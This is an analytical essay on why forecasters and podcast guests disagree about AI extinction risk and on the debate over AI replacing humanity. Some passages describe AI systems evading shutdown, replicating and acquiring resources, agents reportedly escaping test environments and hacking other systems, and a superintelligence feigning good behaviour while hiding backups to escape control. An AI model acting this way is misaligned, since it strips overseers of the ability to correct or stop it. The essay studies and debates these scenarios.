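Timing matters even more for priorities. The concerned group put 35% on one of these outcomes before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the years from 2200 to 3023. The skeptics put 7.6%, 12% and 20% on the same periods. Suppose a project today has effects that fade, so it would remove 1% of the risk before 2100, 0.1% of the risk in the following century and 0.01% of the risk after that. It would reduce the total risk by about 0.35 percentage points on the concerned group's forecasts and 0.09 on the skeptics'. The project is worth about four times as much to the concerned group, even if both groups consider the outcomes equally bad. If its effects never faded, it would be worth about the same to both.

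Similar totals imply similar priorities only if work done now can still reduce harm centuries later. The survey didn't cover this question of tractability. A skeptic might reasonably prefer to wait, since people in 2150 will know far more about the AI systems of their time. But if early choices about AI are hard to reverse, even harm after 2200 could be a reason to act today.

Some skeptics thought the difference in probability shouldn't matter for policy. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity call for the same response, because both are "too damn high". That is a good argument for governments to do something about AI, but it doesn't help them decide how much to spend on AI rather than on pandemics, a decision that a 25-fold difference in risk could change.

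### What the groups still disagree about

The largest remaining difference is about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future and hold as much power over us as we held over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never. These forecasts differ on the probability and timing of displacement but don't measure how bad it would be, and some participants did not necessarily regard it as bad.

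The skeptics' date is surprising, since they expected very capable AI by 2100. They explained that thinking well is not enough to run the world. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and a long tail of important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that people would have powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

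Another dispute about probability is whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Skeptics pointed to people in remote places and doubted that an AI would bother to hunt them down. Concerned participants replied that an AI could wipe out humanity as a side effect of using the Earth's resources. As a rough estimate, dividing the first row of the table by the second suggests that, if AI killed most people, the concerned group would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 60% and the skeptics at about 12%, a fivefold difference. Their estimates of the chance that AI will kill most people differ 32-fold, so this earlier step accounts for more of the disagreement. That step depends partly on how likely AI systems are to develop dangerous goals, which the groups also disputed.

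The groups also disagreed about how well society will respond, which affects both probability and tractability. Skeptics expected people to notice the danger and act. That expectation lowers their forecasts but doesn't show how much one more safety researcher would add.

The median concerned participant put the risk at 18% if the United States adopts at least five of 12 proposed AI policies by the end of 2030, and at about 28% if it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants were describing the kind of world in which such laws pass, rather than the laws' effects. Governments might pass them because AI had already done something alarming, or because they had become better at dealing with AI in general. The difference of ten percentage points therefore does not show how much risk the policies would remove, even though it looks like a measure of tractability.

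### How the project scored a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that people could confirm or rule out by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated what the forecast would have to be if it did not.

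For example, suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that AI models will learn to copy themselves and evade shutdown by 2030, and she would then raise her estimate to 35%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15% if this doesn't happen, because 25% × 35% + 75% × 15% = 20%. Her expected change in belief is

(25% × 15 points) + (75% × 5 points) = 7.5 points

She doesn't know which way her estimate will move, but she expects it to move by 7.5 points on average. An event that would double her estimate but has only a one in a thousand chance would score about 0.04 points. A good crux therefore has to be reasonably likely as well as important.

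Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this score, in which a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a rise from 15% to 18%. They compare each crux with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. The forecaster's crux scores only about 4% of that maximum, even though its answer could raise her forecast from 20% to 35%. A crux that scores 5% can therefore still change a forecast substantially.

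A crux can also bring two people's forecasts closer together. The best crux for this was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The researchers illustrate its effect with the pair of participants whose result was the median.

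| | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The skeptic gave the crux a 15% chance of happening, and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%. The researchers averaged these to about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than today. On their logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. The expected gap shrinks because the dangerous abilities will probably not appear by 2030, in which case the concerned participant becomes less worried. If the abilities do appear, the two participants end up further apart.

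Even the best crux closes so little of the gap for several reasons. Seventy years would still remain between 2030 and 2100. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. And if one question could settle the matter, the groups would probably already disagree less. But the 5% figure is for one crux, and the institute did not ask what participants would think if several came true together. Evidence that builds up by 2030 could therefore close more of the gap than any single crux.

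Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own risk estimate to 6%, but the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. Some answers were also unstable. When asked what the risk would be if two AI disasters of increasing size happened by 2030, the concerned group gave a median of 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour.

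### Arguments with many steps

The groups also reasoned differently. Skeptics tended to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants tended to list what must go right for humanity to survive. Each group tended to conclude that the things on its list were unlikely to all happen. The choice of list can greatly change the estimated risk. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, all five will happen about 3% of the time. The risk is therefore about 3% if extinction requires all five steps, and about 97% if survival does. *Why They Disagree*, a text analysis of podcast interviews, also examines such differences in basic premises.

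According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with multiple steps. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the results on a forum, one commenter asked whether the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only about AI might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

Another commenter replied that the burden of proof explains the difference. Skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, which takes several steps whatever their usual style of reasoning. A third comment accepted this explanation but argued that it doesn't make the conclusion any more likely, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. It added that failing to persuade people with a good record of prediction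 is strong evidence against an argument, especially when its believers would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

The weight given to the skeptics' doubts should depend on how relevant their forecasting record is. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, so it gives little indication of how well the skeptics can forecast the effects of a new technology in 2100.

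### How the forecasts have held up

The superforecasters' record on AI itself is poor so far. A September 2025 follow-up checked some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated progress, and the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI later achieved. The superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

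This counts against the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI, but not against their argument that killing everyone is hard, so they could still be right about extinction.

Expectations for AI have risen since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports new forecasts from its expert panel, LEAP. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Still, people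 can expect AGI this century and think the risk is low. The skeptics of 2023 gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 but only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe.

Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In May 2026, the best model achieved 80% success on tasks of about three hours. In November, METR reported that the length of tasks models can complete with 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length for 80% success grew at the same rate, it passed eight hours in October 2026.

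Most of the 2030 cruxes are still open, including the one about METR. Its wording may cause trouble. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong thought that, on one reading, the third condition would take a team of human engineers to meet. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. Another crux lists hacking without instructions among its behaviours, but it also requires the developers to respond by trying to disable or destroy the system. A fall in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would have reassured the skeptics slightly, but that now looks very unlikely. In November the economist Jason Furman said data center construction was set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

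One crux has almost certainly come true. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. In 2023 the skeptics had given such a result a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Neither group expected it to change their views much. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't.

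## Where podcast guests disagree about extinction risk

The forecasting project took weeks of its participants' time and could only study people who agreed to take part. Three business-school researchers, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, instead looked for the sources of disagreement in existing conversations. For *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), they used language models to analyze what guests have said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where interviews usually last two to three hours. Their main finding on extinction risk is that optimists and pessimists differ mostly over how AI will develop and what it will cause, and much less over values. If that is right, the dispute is mainly about probability and tractability, and very little about badness.

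### From a conversation to a chain of premises

The researchers used episodes 1 to 493 of the podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two they couldn't get. Language models summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. The models then listed each guest's conclusions, the premises behind them and how those premises fit together. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final choice. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, most based on four to seven premises.

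Every premise has one of five types. The first version of *Why They Disagree* had no separate type for forecasts.

| Type | What the premise states | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term means or covers | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood |
| Factual | What is or was the case | Developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet |
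| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive AI attacks |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable |

People often leave premises unstated when they argue, so the models also added the ones a guest's argument needed. For example, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy argued that a permanently safe superintelligence would need software with no bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever built complex software like that.

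On extinction risk, the models found 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Matching every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 without the pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models asked three questions about these pairs:

1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the pair is not a real disagreement. The models judged 7,526 pairs, or 82%, to be in real conflict.
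2. Where do the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing? Each clash gets one of the five types.
3. If the speakers settled one clash, would another disappear? A clash that would disappear is "derivative", and one that doesn't depend on any other is a "root".

Suppose one guest thinks strict rules would be bad because AI will stay weak for a century, and another thinks they would be good because AI will soon be powerful. Their different value judgments about the rules stem from their different forecasts, since they would probably agree about the rules if they agreed about the forecast.

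### Mostly causes and forecasts

On extinction risk, guests are more likely to disagree about some types of premise than others. If they were equally likely to disagree about every type, each type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises, but the shares differ a lot.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
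| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Guests often argue from facts but seldom dispute each other's facts. Two thirds of the roots of their disagreements are about what causes what or what will happen.

Disagreements about values are underrepresented only among the roots. Guests clash over values about as often as we would expect, since evaluative clashes make up about 16% of all clashes and evaluative premises make up almost exactly the same share of all premises. But the models judged many of those clashes to depend on something else, as in the example about rules. The two models that worked separately both matched the final label, root or derivative, 72.5% of the time. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains of premises without reservation, but they checked only how the chains were extracted, not how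 pairs were compared. Still, clashes over causal claims and forecasts far outnumber clashes over values, whether we count only roots or all clashes.

In the debate about AI companions and human relationships, only 26% of the 1,030 opposed pairs were in real conflict by the same method. Evaluative clashes made up 29.6% of the roots and definitional ones 10.4%, both well above their shares in the extinction debate. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion chatbot company, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better straight away. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute such measurements but preferred real human contact, so better data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement. Causal claims were still the largest group of roots in this debate, at 42.3%. Values made up a larger share of the roots than of the premises, but the sample was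 small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Some of the disagreement about extinction may exist because the guests spoke in different years. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. A guest who said this in 2019 can be paired with a pessimist who spoke in 2025, after several years of rapid progress. The two might have agreed if they had spoken at the same time.

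### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The researchers closely examine one pair of guests, Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. LeCun led AI research at Meta when he appeared on the podcast in March 2024, three months before Yampolskiy. He concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and can be managed through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

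LeCun also argues that language models add little to what a would-be bioweapon maker could find with a search engine, and that personal AI assistants will filter out manipulation the way email programs filter out spam. Yampolskiy's argument is only about superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements between the two men.

| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet people with bad intentions | Forecast, root |
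| If some AIs go rogue, people can use good AIs against them | An existential risk allows no second chance | Causal, root |
| Technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures | An existential risk allows no second chance | Factual, root |
| Developers can add guardrails step by step | Permanent safety would take extremely complex software with zero bugs for a century or more | Causal, derivative |
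| Developers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | Checking a system never gives 100% certainty, especially if it modifies itself | Factual, derivative |
| Better AI systems are more controllable, and therefore safer | A self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere | Causal, derivative |
| Turbojets became safe through decades of fine-tuning | A permanently safe superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine | Causal, derivative |

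The models treated all four derivative clashes as consequences of the first one, about gradual progress. Skeptics in the forecasting project also tended to see change as gradual, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). But the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* suggests that Yampolskiy's view does not depend on rapid progress. He allows that developers may control the next few models well. When Fridman suggests that the danger may be decades away instead of years, Yampolskiy replies that if this is their only disagreement, "I can go with that". He objects that AI systems will eventually outgrow any method of control, and that slow progress would only postpone this.

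The other two sources of disagreement both depend on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so they amount to one. This disagreement is the most important, because the two men agree about more than their conclusions suggest. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun accepts that there will be no mathematical proof of safety and that guardrails will sometimes fail. But he expects people to correct them when they do, and calls it ridiculous to think that a slight mistake would kill us.

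Someone could therefore accept a version of both conclusions, believing that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and that the risk from AI is overstated. Similarly, nobody can guarantee that a jet will never crash, but flying is safe enough for most people. However, LeCun and Yampolskiy can't both be right about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

LeCun also makes an argument about motives that Yampolskiy's chain doesn't address. He says that a desire to dominate is hardwired into social species such as humans and wolves, but not into orangutans, which are nearly as intelligent as we are. He expects people to design AI systems to be submissive, so he sees no reason to think the systems will want power. Elsewhere in his interview, Yampolskiy denies that developers design modern AI in this sense. He says they set up a model, feed it data and computing power as if watering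 a plant, and then find out what has grown. LeCun partly agrees, saying that today's language models are not controllable. He is confident in a different kind of system, which would pursue explicit objectives with guardrails built in.

### What each conclusion implies for priorities

Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilization in the next hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that controlling it forever is impossible, which is a claim about how preventable the disaster is rather than how likely. In his introduction to the episode, Fridman puts Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability at 99.99% or higher.

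Getting from "nobody can guarantee safety" to "disaster is almost certain" takes some further steps. Yampolskiy supplies one of them when he says that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually go wrong. If a system makes N decisions, each with an independent chance q of failing, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

A billion decisions a second for a century comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. Even if each had only a one in a billion billion chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 96%. But if people could recover from all but one in a thousand failures, the chance of an unrecoverable one would be only about 0.3%, so LeCun could accept everything Yampolskiy says about bugs and still think the risk is low.

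Yampolskiy would object that the failures of a superintelligent system are not random accidents. A system that wanted to escape control might behave well for a decade while it gathered resources and made backups. The first failure anyone noticed could then be fatal, and recovering from earlier, smaller mistakes would have taught people little about it. This is a better argument for a high probability than the one about bugs, but it depends on AI systems developing goals of their own, which LeCun doubts.

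Yampolskiy also says that ten times the computing power makes AI more capable, but that ten times the money would not get ten times the safety out of a research organization. He is describing diminishing returns, not claiming that extra money achieves nothing, and he says that any safety work seems like a good idea at the moment because nobody is slowing down. His main proposal is to stop building general superintelligence until developers can show that they know how to control it, which would mean a permanent ban if they never can. He doubts that people will listen, and expects a ban to become harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. Although he calls the problem "unsolvable" because he thinks control is impossible, he still sees action as worthwhile, since people could choose not to build superintelligence.

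LeCun concludes that the risk is both "overstated", which is a claim about probability, and "manageable", which is a claim about what people can do. He would say that turbojet makers have no separate safety group because safety is part of designing a good engine, and he thinks the same is true of AI. On this view the problem is very solvable, but extra safety work would achieve little because ordinary engineering will solve it anyway. His low estimate of the risk already assumes that engineers will do this work.

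The two men differ most sharply over restricting AI. Yampolskiy compares the open release of powerful AI systems to giving weapons to psychopaths. LeCun thinks the concentration of power in a few companies' closed systems is a much bigger danger than anything else, and that restricting access to AI would make it worse. So LeCun would consider net harmful a restriction that Yampolskiy values because it reduces the risk of extinction.

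The five types of premise don't separate probability from tractability. "A self-modifying system will escape control" and "guardrails will keep AI safe" are both causal claims, but the first is about what might happen and the second is about what people can do to prevent it. So although 40.1% of root disagreements are causal, we can't tell from that figure how much of the dispute is about probability and how much is about tractability.

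### Whether the method misses disagreements about values

Guests rarely say why extinction would be bad. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the study, compared with 9% of the factual premises and 5% of the forecasts. The value judgments they fill in are likely to be conventional, so this method might miss a guest's private view that replacement by AI would be no great loss.

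The researchers write that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is a natural reading of the interviews, but neither man's extracted chain of argument contains an evaluative premise, stated or inferred, so the agreement about values is the researchers' interpretation.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong have two replies to the objection that they have mistaken silence for agreement. The first is that their method infers unstated values, which can then count as disagreements, as they do in the debate about companionship. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the method can't detect values at all. One of the two premises behind Huberman's disagreement with Kuyda was unstated, but it was easy to guess because he had said openly that he preferred human contact.

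Their other reply is that participants in the adversarial collaboration had months to bring up their values, yet the disagreement was still traced to forecasts and causes. That is useful independent evidence, but the collaboration's main question was only about how likely a catastrophe was, not how bad it would be.

An interviewer's questions matter in a similar way. Yampolskiy told Fridman that some people think it might be better if a superintelligent society replaced us. Fridman responded with a scenario in which an AI sets out to remove violent people and ends up removing everyone, then changed the subject to LeCun without asking whether being replaced would be bad. Fridman also chose the guests, many of them scientists and technology entrepreneurs, so their reasons may not be typical.

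On the other hand, the evaluative type includes some disputes that aren't about how bad extinction would be. The models gave this label to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which is about standards of evidence. The researchers also used it for a dispute over whether anyone can validly assign a probability to AI doom. Open disagreement among these guests about how bad extinction would be may therefore be even rarer than the 11.1% figure implies.

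Some of the disagreement is about how bad human extinction would be. The researchers' list of arguments includes four optimistic ones in which machines, which can hibernate and repair themselves, carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans die out. Two pessimistic arguments start from the same abilities and conclude that the long-term future belongs to machines. The two sides expect much the same thing to happen, but differ over whether to welcome it. Since one person could hold both conclusions, the first of the three questions might filter out such a pair before the models checked for a clash of values. One guest went further and argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a biological disaster, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose and interesting things would go on happening in the universe.

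## The dispute over AI replacing humanity

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. "Well, yes, I am pro-human," Musk replied. The disagreement apparently ended their friendship, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

Musk and Page could have agreed on every forecast about AI and still quarrelled. Suppose both put the chance of succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the main bearer or director of the future, at 30%, and a proposed law would cut it to 29%. Let D be how much worse succession would be than a human future. If Musk thinks D is 1, the law is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to him. If Page thinks succession would be better by one unit, D is −1 and the law is worth −0.01 to him. Evidence that the law would cut the chance by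 more than one percentage point would widen their disagreement over its value.

### What the advocates say

The roboticist Hans Moravec has written that he is less alarmed than many people because he considers future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, similarly says that parents guide their children without controlling them like machines, and that eventually the children "grow into their own beings. AI will be no different." Both quotations come from *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit.

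The comparison of AI systems to children is a reason to let AI systems become independent, but a weak reason to accept an early end to humanity. Children usually inherit the world after their parents have lived full lives, and killing one's family is not part of growing up.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, holds events about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) covers one held in New York in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is the torch now carrying its flame. If AI could spread the flame much further and have better experiences than any we can imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

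His guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and they didn't all want the same outcome. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on, because developers have trained AI on human writing.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He argues from thermodynamics that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more energy and converts it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". People put out wildfires even though they also turn stored energy into entropy. Even if Verdon is right about the physics,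 he has only forecast what will happen, which doesn't show that people should help bring it about.

### Four separate claims

People who welcome succession may be saying that it is likely, that nobody can prevent it, that it would be good (or at least not bad), or that we should hasten it. Someone can hold any of these views without holding all of them.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee called this "not my preferred outcome", but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no other way for things to go after that. He added that it was still much better than everyone dying.

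Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks this attitude is common. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, he described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball thinks it is neither. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that believers in the consensus would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment and disempowerment than it has. That is better evidence about the speed of the change than about its outcome. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

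Sorting these people's words by claim takes some interpretation. A dash means that the words quoted here don't address the claim.

| | Likely? | Impossible to prevent? | Good, or not bad? | Worth hastening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | – | Not bad | – |
| Sutton | Yes | – | Not bad | – |
| Faggella | – | – | Good, if the successor is worthy | – |
| Effective accelerationism | Yes | Yes | Good | Yes |
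| The AI lab employee | Yes | Yes | Bad, but better than extinction | – |
| Ball | Less than others think | No | Bad | No |

The claim that succession is inevitable is about tractability. If it is true, no project can lower the probability of succession, so Δp is zero and money spent on prevention is wasted. Whether succession would be good is a separate question, since most people think death is bad even though it is inevitable.

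Even if AI will inevitably replace humanity, that is no reason to hasten it. If succession were certain to happen by 2100 and extra investment in AI would bring it forward to 2090, the investment would replace ten years of human civilization with ten years of its successor. People should support the investment if they think the successor would be better, and pay to delay succession if they think it would be worse.

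People also call an outcome inevitable when they only mean that they can't stop it alone. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil write that the only real choice is to hasten the technological revolution or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". That may be true of a single company, since a rival can take its place, but it isn't true of all the companies together or of governments that could restrain them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Teslo told a reporter that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

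Barnett himself may once have thought the outcome was preventable. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* says that Barnett's writing from 2023 described ways to disrupt a similar scenario, such as using AI to help people forecast and coordinate. Kulveit thinks Barnett went from calling the outcome very bad to calling it inevitable, good and worth speeding up, and forgot his own arguments against inevitability. But Kulveit says he missed much of what Barnett wrote in between, which may explain the change.

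### Killing, displacement and consent

Whether succession would be bad also depends on how it happens. Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have their own hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than how the two species compare, and that aliens who want to kill us aren't as superior as they believe. He would find succession easiest to accept if the AI didn't want to take over violently.

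In his optimistic story, nobody uses force. AIs and cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy, while most humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, perhaps because they enjoy sexbots more than real relationships. On a person-affecting view, there may be little wrong with this if everyone who ever lives has a good life. The case against it is mostly about control. Each company that gives a decision to AI, and each couple that decides not to have children, may choose freely, but nobody has chosen the combined result, which is the end of humanity.

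Humanity could also decide openly to hand over the future to AI. Kulveit accepts that a much wiser humanity might do so after long reflection. But he thinks most people want their children to inherit the world, so in practice succession would require force or trickery. He also argues that people alive today have no right to make such a decision for the humans who might otherwise exist. On a strict person-affecting view, this last argument fails, because people who never exist lose nothing. Even on that view, if 70% of humanity voted to be the last generation, there would still be the question of what to do about the other 30%, who might want grandchildren.

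For a total utilitarian, how AI replaces humanity matters much less than the well-being of whoever comes afterwards, and some even argue that a future shaped by a misaligned AI could be very valuable.

### Preferring our own kind

Some people reject succession however good the successor would be. One of them, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, admits that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to defend, and appeals instead to an innate biological preference for our own kind. We prefer our relatives to strangers with similar traits, and we wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilize them to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

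One opponent of replacing humanity with AI would understand someone who said that humanity's end was certain and that at least AI would live on, but cannot accept that we should choose this end because AI would be better. This writer also thinks the existential risk from AI is low, so someone can strongly oppose the replacement of humanity without expecting it to happen.

This preference still allows a lot of change. The author does not object to apes evolving into humans, because each generation came from the last and nobody replaced them. The author contrasts this with a world in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

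One reader replied that we shouldn't act on a preference just because it is hardwired, since people also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents. Another reader thought this was a poor comparison, because the urge to hurt people gets in the way of the other things we want, while we can usually love our families without giving up much else.

Successionists often object, as Page did, that favoring humans is a form of bigotry, like favoring one race. Alexander thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. His example works well against the view that AI may replace humans by killing them, but less well when the successor leaves everyone in peace.

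Another problem with the argument from partiality is that if humans may favor humans because they are our own kind, AI systems could favor AI systems for the same reason. The argument therefore can't persuade a neutral judge that a human future would be better. It does give humans a reason to defend themselves while they still can, which may be all its supporters need.

It is also weaker for the distant future. One reader of a different essay disagreed with successionism but felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, and didn't expect either to be closer to the reader's own values. New evidence about AI would do little to settle this disagreement, because it is about which future beings a person counts as "us".

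### Whether the successor would feel anything

An AI successor to humanity might have no value if it felt nothing. In Alexander's pessimistic story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, and no part of the system is conscious. He expects the default outcome to fall between this and his optimistic story.

His main worry is that only a few of the many useful ways to process information may involve consciousness, in which case a system could outcompete us without experiencing anything. He would also find a successor easier to accept if it consisted of many distinct individuals and cared about art and philosophy. An AI that developers had optimized for only one goal might not care about music.

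Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, but Alexander doesn't expect this to happen by default. For about ten years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a strong human player working with a chess engine could beat the engine alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander thinks any similar period for humans merged with AI will be over before the technology for merging exists.

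Many successionists share his concern about consciousness. Faggella's argument depends on AI being able to carry the flame. According to a commenter who had followed Verdon's reasoning, Verdon also expects AI to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future in which nothing was. At least some people on both sides agree that a universe without consciousness would be a disaster. They disagree about how likely the default successor is to be conscious, and there is no accepted test for consciousness in AI.

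Suppose a human future is worth 60, a conscious successor would be worth 100, and an unconscious one would be worth nothing. If the chance that the successor is conscious is 50%, then:

- replacing humanity without checking is worth 50% × 100 = 50
- keeping the human future is worth 60
- waiting for a reliable test, and replacing humanity only if the successor passes, is worth 50% × 100 + 50% × 60 = 80

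Even someone who thinks a conscious successor would be far better than us should therefore prefer to wait, unless waiting would lose more than 20. A supporter of acceleration could answer that the loss would be high because a war might destroy humanity first or a less careful developer might build the successor, but those forecasts need their own evidence.

Alexander concludes that the kind of AI he would trust with the future won't appear by default, and that people should work to create it.

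### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit is more interested in why people come to believe successionism than in whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. Many people are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort by casting AI developers as heroes and the end of humanity as progress. Kulveit expects such ideas to spread whether or not they are true.

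This account doesn't show that successionism is false, since people can believe something true because it comforts them. One reader complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that a very similar essay could be written about the spread of concern for AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping worries about how belief in AI doom spreads, and had notes for an essay on it.

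The account can weaken the evidence from successionism's popularity. If AI developers would find the view attractive even if it were false, the fact that many of them accept it is little evidence of whether it is true.

Kulveit believes that successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, and he argues against them directly in an appendix. One of his arguments is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might eventually be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. This objection applies to Faggella's idea of a worthy successor only if he moves from the first claim to the second. Requiring a successor to be worthy seems, by itself, to be a reason to stop an unworthy one.

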